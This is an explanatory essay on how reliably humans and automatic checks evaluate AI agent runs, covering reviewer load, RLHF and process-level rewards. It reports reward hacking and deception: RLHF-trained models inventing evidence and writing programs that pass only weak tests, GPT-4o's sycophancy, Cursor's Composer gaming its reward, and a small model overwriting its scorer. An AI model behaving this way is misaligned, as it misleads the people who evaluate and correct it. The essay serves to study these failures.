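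About 62% of users had already either bypassed permission requests altogether or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. These users may have been tired of interruptions, but they turned the requests off deliberately rather than through inattention. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

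### Fatigue or justified trust?

The same question arises when colleagues review an agent's finished code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that had told its engineers to double their output with AI. The study covers 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes, which a colleague normally reviews) from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, about 90% carried the company's label for AI-written work.

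| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per month | 1 (baseline) | 3.1 times as many |
| Developers who reviewed | 1 (baseline) | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

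The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled, so these percentages don't mean that reviewers were doing less. The figures imply that the company's staff commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, and that the number with no human review grew about ninefold. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the amount to read grew by more than these counts show.

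The reviewers commented as often as before, so they were not obviously exhausted. They seem more likely to have had a fixed amount of time for careful review and to have let everything else through. He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality to suggest that this was a mistake. The company later reversed a slightly smaller share of changes, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

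This only weakly supports the view that the trust was justified. A change is reversed only after someone notices a problem, and people who examine less code may notice fewer problems. The measures also miss flaws that make software harder to maintain, and developers may have used AI for safer changes. A reviewer who approved a change without comment may also have read every line and found nothing to object to. To tell trust from neglect, the company could have had new reviewers closely examine a random sample of the changes approved without comment.

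He and colleagues also compared AI-written changes with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written changes were no less likely to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer from first review to completion. Reviewers therefore don't seem to have checked changes less carefully because AI wrote them, and the pressure on them came from the total volume of changes.

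Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no signs of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests that did show signs of AI use, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people accounted for it. Among contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before they had AI agents to write their code, so some of the gap reflects how they already worked.

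## What do these errors do to a model trained on the feedback?

When a reviewer approves a flawed change and developers train a model on that verdict, they make similar work more likely in future runs. The harm depends largely on whether evaluators' mistakes follow a pattern. Random mistakes mostly weaken the training signal, but if evaluators share a bias, the model learns to produce whatever they over-reward.

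### Two panels with the same error rates

Suppose a developer gives an agent 1 point for every run that evaluators accept and 0 for every run they reject. On average, a sound run then earns 1 minus the false negative rate, and a flawed run earns the false positive rate. The difference is

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) uses J to measure the strength of the training signal when mistakes are random. The paper surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic checks, but the same arithmetic applies to human evaluators. An evaluator who accepts 90% of sound runs and 40% of flawed ones has a J of 0.5 (0.9 − 0.4), so the signal is half as strong as it would be without errors but still favours sound runs. At a J of 0, the model learns nothing from the verdicts, and below 0, it is rewarded more for flawed runs than for sound ones.

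Now suppose a second panel has the same error rates, but a polished closing summary sways its members. A quarter of the flawed runs have such a summary, and the panel accepts all of them. It accepts 20% of the other flawed runs, so it still accepts 40% of flawed runs overall. But a flawed run with a polished summary earns an average of 1 point, while a sound run earns 0.9.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard formula for what RLHF would produce if training worked perfectly:

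new probability of an output ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here ∝ means "proportional to", and β is the strength of the optimisation, meaning how far developers let rewards pull the model from its starting behaviour. The table applies the formula to an agent whose runs start out 80% sound, 15% flawed with a plain summary and 5% flawed with a polished summary.

| Optimisation strength (β) | Sound runs, random mistakes | Sound runs, shared bias | False positive rate of the biased panel |
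|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| 5 | 98% | 90% | 96% |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 68% | Nearly 100% |
| 40 | Nearly 100% | 23% | Nearly 100% |

A little training helps even with the biased panel, because it removes most of the plainly flawed runs. Further training replaces sound runs with flawed but polished ones. The panel judges runs the same way throughout this example, but its false positive rate more than doubles because nearly all the remaining flawed runs are the kind it accepts. Developers who relied on a rate measured before training would badly underestimate the rate afterwards.

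### How much noise training tolerates

Experiments with artificial errors broadly fit this picture. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of maths questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from about 5% to 72% on a standard test, compared with 76% when all rewards were correct. Tolerance varies between models, though. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong. Reward models can also work despite random mistakes in their training labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model trained with 25% random labels scored 0.80 on a benchmark, close to its result with clean labels. With entirely random labels it scored 0.53, about the same as guessing.

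Mistakes with a pattern can do much more damage than random ones. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained models on arithmetic using rewards from an automated checker, not from people, and the researchers designed the checker's errors. When the checker accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", the trained model got 0.6% of problems right, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct checker. A trigger that got wrong answers accepted only half the time did not have this effect, because using it brought too little extra reward.

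Human mistakes are probably a mixture of the two kinds. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that about 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, the chat preference dataset discussed earlier, are unreliable. It also notes that people disagree more on complex or ambiguous requests, so the errors are not spread evenly. If the same is true of agent runs, labels will be least reliable on the hardest tasks.

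In some cases, people's choices contradict the reward more often than random choices would. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human preferences with the known reward in two datasets from Adroit, a simulated robot hand. The preferences contradicted the reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in the other, while random choices would have done so about half the time. People either misjudged what they saw or cared about something the reward left out.

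### The first direct test with people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training for human approval makes errors harder for people to catch. It compared two small language models before and after RLHF. One answered two-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words) and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs for algorithmic problems, which had an average of 34 tests each.

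The researchers used three substitutes for human verdicts during training. For the questions, they used one reward model trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments of the same kind, and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies.

For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed its two simplest tests. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between different evaluators' verdicts (0.63).

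After training, 35 people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the answers. They had three minutes for each answer and could read the full passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know which version of a model had produced the work, and nobody judged the same question twice.

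| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on questions that both versions got wrong, about 100 in each comparison, so a different mix of questions can't explain the rise.

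An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin. If about half of the answers were correct, J was 1 − 2 × 0.585 = −0.17, so evaluators approved wrong answers more often than right ones. Another round of training on those verdicts would push the model away from correct answers. This estimate is rough because it is based on 250 questions and the researchers counted "not sure" as a rejection.

The evaluators put as much effort into judging the trained model as the original. They used the full three minutes per answer with both versions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Depending on the experiment, 71% to 90% of evaluators made more errors when judging the trained model than when judging the original.

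Wen and colleagues also trained versions of the models using the correct answers or the full set of tests as the reward. Accuracy rose, and the false positive rate increased far less than with the human-like rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### What the models learned to do

Before RLHF, the question-answering model's wrong answers often had noticeable flaws. In one case, it began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other. After RLHF, it argued more consistently for its wrong answers, picked passages that seemed to support them, and invented more believable evidence. On a question about open-access publishing, it produced a long false quotation full of economic figures, and an evaluator cited those figures as a reason to agree.

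The programming model learned to write wrong programs that passed simple tests. In one example, the earlier version's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first test an evaluator wrote. The trained version's program passed 26.8% of the official tests but all of the evaluator's tests.

The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (small named parts that each do one job) and more complicated branching, so evaluators relied more on running tests. Its programs contained fewer of the errors that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

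The model need not have intended to deceive anyone to produce these results. In the programming experiment, the researchers modelled the reward on how evaluators worked, so both failed to catch nearly the same errors. A program that passed two simple tests got the full reward whatever else was wrong with it.

### Was the training realistic?

Both models were small, and larger ones might find correct answers more easily or argue for wrong ones more convincingly. The short time limits probably raised the evaluators' error rates, and the study didn't include evaluators with much more or less expertise. The evaluators judged single answers and programs, not agent runs.

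A more serious objection concerns the training itself. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reran one of the question-answering experiments. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it classified 86% to 88% of them as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage at all.

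The model therefore usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it, so persuasive writing was one of the few things left to reward. In the rerun, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then switched to a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the shortened passages alone don't explain the original result.

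Chandna and colleagues reran only the experiment with the general reward model, and they did not repeat the human evaluation. A model that is right 72% of the time could still be more convincing than before when it is wrong, and nobody appears to have tested this. The critics also did not correct and rerun the programming experiment, whose code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs.

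Wen and colleagues told the critics that the limited information was deliberate, since real evaluators also lack time to check everything. The critics object that the paper never mentions this. They accept that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but think the reported effects are inflated.

The increases of 18 to 24 points are therefore a poor guide to ordinary RLHF. They do show that a model can learn to be persuasive instead of accurate when it cannot find the right answer and its judge cannot check. Something similar could happen with long runs if the reward model sees only the agent's closing summary, because it would lack the evidence for that summary, just as the reward models here lacked the passage.

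### What reaches the approved pile

False positives put incorrect work into the training data, because developers often keep approved work and train on it again. Suppose an agent completes 2,000 runs, half of them correct, and evaluators accept 85% of the correct ones. The 85% is an assumption, but the false positive rates come from Wen and colleagues' experiment with the task-specific reward.

| | False positive rate of 41.0% | False positive rate of 65.1% |
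|---|---|---|
| Correct runs approved | 850 | 850 |
| Flawed runs approved | 410 | 651 |
| All runs approved | 1,260 | 1,501 |
| Flawed share of approved runs | 32.5% | 43.4% |

If evaluators accepted only 50% of correct runs, the flawed share would rise from 45% to 57%. In the original example, overall approval rises from 63% to 75% although the agent is no better at its tasks, so a developer who tracked only approval would count this as progress.

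### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. A sycophantic model tends to agree with or please users even when this conflicts with accuracy or good judgment. ChatGPT flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using it each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

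According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and the user ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

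The checks before release did not stop it. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy, and the results of its other behaviour tests looked good. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users and released the update on 24 and 25 April. The problem was clear by 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

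User approval therefore misled OpenAI twice, first as part of the reward and then as evidence that the update was ready. A test that uses the same kind of judgment as the training can't reveal a bias they share. We can't tell from this case how much of the damage the ratings caused, because OpenAI changed several things at once and the account comes from OpenAI itself. The users also may not have overlooked anything, since someone can enjoy a flattering answer without believing that it is accurate.

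Shapira and colleagues provide more controlled evidence that rewards can favour agreement. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a previous reply. For each, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. In about 30% to 40% of cases, the agreeing responses had the higher average score.

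The researchers then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses made the selected one more likely to agree with the user when the reward favoured agreement, and less likely when it favoured correction. This supports the theory that optimisation amplifies whichever tendency the reward favours. It doesn't prove that human raters caused the bias, since a reward model may also score a false answer highly because it can't identify the right one.

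Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the request also rates the answer, because someone who holds a mistaken belief is likely to prefer a response that shares it. This would apply to ChatGPT's users, who rated answers to their own requests, and to anyone who rates an agent's work on their own task.

### Agents that learn from their users

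Cursor, which makes programming tools, trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a process that turns these reactions into rewards and can produce a new version every five hours. In tests with real users, the agent's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

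Cursor's agent, Composer, also learned to avoid penalties without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded any attempt that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make one on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor's engineers noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the reward.

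These failures came from the way Cursor calculated the reward, not from bad judgment by users. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with here than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get something done. That is plausible when the agent refuses to write code, but less plausible for silent defects. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment noticed fewer than half of those. If a user doesn't notice a defect, the edit stays in the code and counts in the agent's favour.

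Cursor's interactions are mostly short, and users usually respond within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect that agents will in future work for hours between responses, giving developers fewer but clearer verdicts, each covering a complete result. But users would have more work to check before each verdict, and a single verdict gives little information about any one step. Cursor notes that one bad tool call among hundreds hardly changes the final reward.

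No published experiment appears to have repeated Wen and colleagues' test with agents. That would mean training an agent on human verdicts about long runs, then measuring whether people miss more of its errors.

### Can automatic checks take over?

Many developers now use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program sets the reward by comparing an answer with a known solution or running code on tests. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a replacement for costly human labelling. Where such a check exists and covers what matters, human error matters less, because fatigue and confident explanations don't affect a program that compares two numbers.

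But automatic checks also make errors. Gupta and Joshi report that four versions of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference, such as 0.5 for 1/2. Rejecting correct answers mainly slows learning, but accepting wrong ones is more dangerous if the model can learn to produce them. In 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, an automated attacker found an incorrect repair that passed the tests.

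A lenient test doesn't always ruin training. In one study, lenient programming tests raised the training reward by about eight points without changing accuracy on separate problems, apparently because the model never learned to exploit gaps in the tests. But when Phi-4-mini, a small model, could overwrite the program that scored it, the model cheated in 99.9% of attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems.

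People also write the tests and reference answers, so some human error remains in the reward, as the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro show. A bad test gives the same wrong verdict on every attempt, whereas different evaluators might make different mistakes. But developers can spend days checking a test they will use thousands of times, and they need to correct it only once.

Other judgments about a long run are hard to turn into a test. A program could add up the charges in the Turin run and compare them with €400, but it would be hard to write one that tests whether a hotel 20 minutes' walk from the station counts as "near". Code style, a common reason the maintainers in METR's study rejected code, is also hard to test. A check of the final answer would also reward an agent that had extracted the solution from hidden files.

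For open-ended work, developers can have a language model judge outputs against a rubric and use its scores as the reward, but the judge has to be accurate. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the model worse than before training, while those with 92% or more improved it. In another study, on medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that a weak judge had credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65% as training continued.

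This trend did not appear with a stronger judge, but when other automated judges compared the answers without the rubric, they still preferred the original model's answers for 78.4% of requests. The stronger judge had applied the rubric more accurately, but the rubric did not describe a good answer well enough. Someone still has to decide what a good answer is and check whether higher scores correspond to better work.

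Gupta and Joshi found no published training studies of automatic checks on long agent runs. The evidence on these checks comes from audits, which can show that a check accepts bad work but not how quickly an agent would learn to produce it.

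## Is feedback on each step better than feedback on the result?

Feedback on the result gives an agent one verdict per run, however long the run is. Process feedback gives a verdict on each step, so it can penalise a wrong step in a run that reached the right answer and show the model where a failed run went wrong. It also takes much more work, and a model can learn to write steps that only look right. In mathematics, process feedback has helped in some experiments and made little difference in others. There is less evidence on whether it trains better agents.

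### What a verdict on the result leaves out

Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, collected human labels for 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs by agents that use tools. Evaluators gave a step +1 if it was correct and advanced the task, 0 if it was neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it was incorrect or harmful. Successful and failed runs both contained a mixture:

| Source of the tasks | Correct steps in failed runs | Incorrect steps in successful runs |
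|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 25.5% | 14.0% |
| GAIA (research on the web and in files) | 27.1% | 12.4% |
| BFCL (tasks with several tools) | 64.3% | 3.8% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 47.3% | 8.0% |

If developers reward only the result, training discourages the correct steps in failed runs and encourages the incorrect steps in successful ones. These effects partly cancel out over many runs because correct steps are more common in successful runs, but the agent needs more runs to learn the same thing than it would with feedback on each step.

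### The first comparisons

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared feedback on each step with feedback on the result, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step. For example, to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still got the correct answer of 12.

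The researchers trained a process reward model, which scores steps, on human labels. Evaluators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that was incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. They did not judge later steps. Steps before the marked one counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones as incorrect. Of 91 applicants, 21 passed an entry test, and the researchers later discarded the work of four who often disagreed with the others. This left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

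For comparison, they trained an outcome reward model by giving every step in a solution the same label, based only on whether the final answer was right. The model being tested made 96 attempts at each problem, and either a vote or a reward model selected one.

| How the model learned | How an attempt was selected | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for right final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
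| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The first two rows show similar rates of wrong answers but different rates of wrong steps. Uesato and colleagues count imitation as process feedback because a human solution shows every step, but nobody judged the model's own steps. The last two rows are a better test of human step labels, and they show only a small benefit. With the process reward model, the share of right answers with a wrong step was 0.5% if a step counted as wrong only when both evaluators objected, and 6.5% if one objection was enough. The 0.9-point difference is therefore well within the evaluators' disagreement.

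The evaluators agreed closely on the first mistake in the training solutions (kappa 0.92, slightly inflated by removing the four evaluators). When they judged whether a solution with a right answer was free of errors, kappa was only 0.34, although they gave the same verdict 87% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a wrong answer usually comes with a clear mistake, while a faulty step behind a right answer is harder to judge. Process feedback is most useful for these faulty steps.

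*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) found a clearer advantage for process feedback, which performed significantly better than outcome feedback on MATH, a harder set of problems. The process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative sample of these problems. The paper's dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 human step labels, roughly 80 times as many as in the earlier study. As in that study, labelling stopped at the first incorrect step. The harder problems and larger dataset could both explain why the results differ.

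Uesato and colleagues also give a reason for process feedback that these experiments did not test. An agent rewarded for overall user satisfaction could increase its reward by steering users towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If users instead rate each action separately, changing their later preferences does not raise the reward for the earlier action.

### The work of labelling steps

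*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that solutions in two common maths test sets average about 7 and 13 steps, so labelling every step takes several times as much work as labelling the answer. Agent runs are often longer. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 runs by coding agents, with more than 63,000 steps, and describes fully manual labelling as "prohibitively expensive". Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels instead, and two people reviewed the complete runs and decided the final labels. Agreement between the two reviewers (kappa) ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, but the shared drafts may have raised it.

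People who evaluate each step also need to understand how the work is done. Uesato and colleagues note that a developer can reward a computer chip's layout for using little power without knowing how to design chips. Anyone who judges the individual design decisions needs that knowledge.

Annotators can agree closely on individual steps when the question is narrow. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three annotators judged whether single actions by computer-using agents fitted the user's task, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84. Another annotator had already removed uninformative steps, such as clicks on empty parts of the screen.

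Fan and colleagues' evaluators, who could consult official solutions and labels from three language models, agreed on 89.1% of steps (kappa 0.77). A separate group labelled 100 of the runs without the models' labels and matched the final labels on 84% of steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models' labels mainly made the work easier and did not add much bias, but either effect could explain the lower figure. Zhang and colleagues' annotators had the harder task of finding the one root-cause step, and they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time.

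### Step-level reward models since 2025

Many newer process reward models for mathematics use few or no human step labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes several alternatives. One is to have a model finish a solution many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer. In the Turin run, if most attempts to finish the booking from step 4 stayed within €400 and hardly any from step 5 did, step 5 would get a low score. These labels measure whether a step tends to lead to a good result, so a wrong step that the model usually repairs can still score well. The method also requires a task that the agent can restart, and a real rail site would charge for every booking.

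*LeanPRM* uses labels from Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, to train a model that reads proofs in ordinary prose. This avoids human labelling but only works for arguments that someone can express formally.

The reward models have had trouble with unfamiliar material. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that existing ones typically failed on problems harder than GSM8K and MATH and did worse than language models that wrote critiques of each step. General-purpose models also miss errors in advanced proofs. Kong and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73% of invalid proofs, but only 55% counting only rejections with an adequate explanation of the error. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 38%, or 35% with an adequate explanation.

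An agent's steps are harder to judge than steps in a calculation. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a reward model for systems that search documents. In these systems, a step can be logically valid but unsupported by the passages the system found. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, so developers have to estimate this from the eventual result.

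Fan and colleagues tested how well 20 language models judge steps. The best matched the human labels on 81.6% of steps but correctly identified the first error in 65.8% of runs (including runs it correctly judged to have no errors). The two models they examined most closely labelled too many steps correct and often failed to recognise neutral ones.

The researchers then had five judges choose among eight attempts at each GAIA task. The published percentages are consistent with 53 tasks. Using step scores to choose among the attempts a judge considered successful solved one to eight more tasks than using the outcome verdict alone. Using only the share of correct steps solved more tasks with two judges and one fewer with each of the other three. Combining step scores with the outcome verdict therefore looks useful for choosing among finished runs, but this experiment did not test whether training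 an agent on step scores would improve the agent.

Fan and colleagues also found that Qwen3-4B, the agent with the lowest success rate, had a relatively high share of correct steps because it gave up early on difficult tasks. Rewarding an agent for its share of correct steps could teach it to give up early too.

Researchers disagree about whether outcome rewards or process rewards, which score each step, are easier to exploit. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* considers outcome rewards safer because a known right answer is hard to manipulate, whereas a model can collect process rewards by writing long, empty steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rates process rewards as harder to exploit. The two sources may be describing different kinds of exploitation, since checking only the final answer gives no credit for empty steps but does reward a right answer reached by invalid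 means.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* argues that using a trained model to judge each step brings back the weaknesses that developers avoided by switching to results a program can check. For developers who can check the result reliably, a step judge would therefore take more resources and could be less reliable, which is probably why some of them preferred to reward results.

### How mistakes add up over a long run

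If an evaluator mislabels each step with probability e, and the mistakes are independent, the probability of labelling all n steps correctly is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If an evaluator mislabels 2% of steps, they will label every step correctly in 87% of seven-step solutions and 64% of 22-step runs. For runs of 156 steps, the average length in *LongRCA Bench*, that falls to about 4% (0.98¹⁵⁶). To label half of the 156-step runs without a mistake, the evaluator could mislabel at most about one step in 225.

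Real error rates may well be higher than 2%. If Fan and colleagues' evaluators made mistakes independently, 89.1% agreement implies that each mislabelled about 6% of steps before they discussed their differences. But mistakes on a long run tend to occur together. An evaluator who overlooks a misread price will probably also accept the later steps that use it. More runs would then have perfect labels than the formula predicts, and the rest would have more mistakes each.

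The same multiplication can distort a reward model's score. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. If each step is 98% likely to be correct, an eight-step solution scores 0.85 and a 156-step run scores 0.04. Developers who used this score to compare runs would favour shorter ones, even if every step of a longer run was correct.

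### Which mistakes training can survive

Training doesn't require every label in a run to be correct. At an error rate of 2%, about 153 of the 156 labels are correct. J, the measure of signal strength from the last section, is 0.96 (1 − 0.02 − 0.02), so sound steps still receive much more reward on average than flawed ones. A mistaken label in one run is also likely to conflict with correct labels for similar steps in other runs.

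Uesato and colleagues' outcome reward model judged steps more accurately than the labels it was trained on. Those labels marked every step of a failed solution as incorrect, including sound steps before the first mistake. The model's predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, compared with 77% for its training labels. The researchers suspect that the model found it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the final answer. They warn that the finding may not hold in other domains, where bad steps are more likely to lead to good results.

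As with verdicts on whole runs, mistakes that follow a pattern are more dangerous than random ones. Suppose three of every 156 steps claim a check the agent never made, such as "I have confirmed the total", and evaluators accept them all. The error rate is still about 2%, but the agent earns full reward for these claims and can learn to write more of them. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) found a similar effect with process reward models. Training produced nearly perfect scores while accuracy stagnated, and 43% of the gain in reward came from style. *VeriGate* (2026) advises against using such models as the main reward.

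Consistently blaming the wrong step would also teach the agent to avoid the wrong action. In the Turin run, evaluators who always penalised the booking at step 6, and not the misreading at step 5, would discourage the agent from booking a hotel that it believed it could afford. If each evaluator instead blamed a nearby step at random, some of the blame would fall on the misreading, and the agent could still learn to avoid it, though more slowly.

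Developers can limit the damage by rewarding changes in progress. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends a method called potential-based reward shaping. In its simplest form, each step earns

Φ(after the step) − Φ(before the step)

where Φ is an estimate of progress so far. Over a whole run, the intermediate values cancel. If Φ has the same value at the end of every run, the total depends only on the starting point and the reward for the final result, so even bad estimates cannot change which behaviour earns the most. They can still slow learning. This protection has a cost, because a right answer with a wrong step behind it then earns as much as a sound solution.

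### Separate scores and sub-goals

Rosset and colleagues score the process and the outcome separately, and judge the process by sub-goals instead of single actions. In one of their examples, an agent had to list the members of two bands and find the net worth of the one with the longest last name. The agent lost points for choosing Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, but not on the next criterion, which was to find the net worth of whichever member it had identified.

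The table applies this approach to the Turin run, using an invented rubric with two points per criterion:

| Sub-goal | Points if judged by what the agent knew | Points if the early mistake counts again |
|---|---|---|
| Read the train fare correctly | 0 | 0 |
| Book trains for the right days | 2 | 2 |
| Choose a hotel near the station | 2 | 2 |
| Keep the hotel within the remaining budget | 2 | 0 |
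| Report the true total | 0 | 0 |
| Process score | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The agent keeps its points for the hotel budget in the first column because €330 was less than the €338 that appeared to be available. It loses the points for the report in both columns because both charges were already visible to it. The outcome score is a failure in both columns.

Judging sub-goals also gives evaluators fewer chances to make a mistake than judging every action. Ten judgments with an error rate of 2% would all be correct 82% of the time. The error rate would probably be higher because each sub-goal covers more evidence than a single action, but even at 5%, all ten would be correct 60% of the time. Rosset and colleagues' evaluators still agreed less on process than on outcome.

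Fan and colleagues use the opposite rule for later steps. Once an agent makes a mistake, every step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to an unrelated part of the task. This prevents the agent from earning credit for work that looks sensible but rests on a mistake. They tested the rule with three of the judges that chose among attempts at GAIA tasks. The rule raised the number of tasks solved from 27 to 34 out of 53 when the judge was DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning, and from 28 to 31 when it was Gemini 3 Flash. The number fell from 28 to 26 when the judge was DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning, so the rule seems to help only judges that can follow an error through a run.

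Developers who train on both process and outcome scores also have to decide how to weight them, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that the two can conflict. Suppose the reward is w × process + (1 − w) × outcome. An agent that does everything right but finds the hotel sold out has a process score of 1 and an outcome score of 0, so its reward is w. A careless agent that succeeds with a process score of 0.4 gets 1 − 0.6w. If w is above 0.625, the careful agent gets the higher reward despite failing.

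## Which aids make evaluators more accurate?

Scoring process and outcome separately is only useful if evaluators score both accurately. Developers have tried to help evaluators with better displays, AI critics, stricter procedures and rules for choosing which runs to read. These aids can make verdicts more accurate, save time or merely make evaluators more confident, but few studies of agent runs have measured accuracy.

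### Displays that make a run easier to read

AgentGUI is a program that shows a long run as a timeline, with separate views for the agent's reasoning, tool calls, files and terminal commands. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (*AgentGUI*, 2026) compared it with the agent software's built-in display. Eight people each answered 14 or 15 questions about one run in each display. They averaged 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI, 38% less than the 145 seconds they averaged with the built-in display. They also reported less mental effort and frustration with AgentGUI.

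They also answered 93% of the questions correctly with AgentGUI, compared with 80% with the standard display. The 80% average includes one score of 50%, and without it the average would be about 84%.

Participants answered questions such as where the agent had spent its time or which files it had produced, and the quiz included guidance on where to look. They did not have to decide whether a run had succeeded, or find an error without knowing there was one. An evaluator of the Turin run could probably find the two charges faster in such a display, but would still have to think of adding them up. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did test people on hidden errors, and their redesigned display made people more confident but did not help them find more errors.

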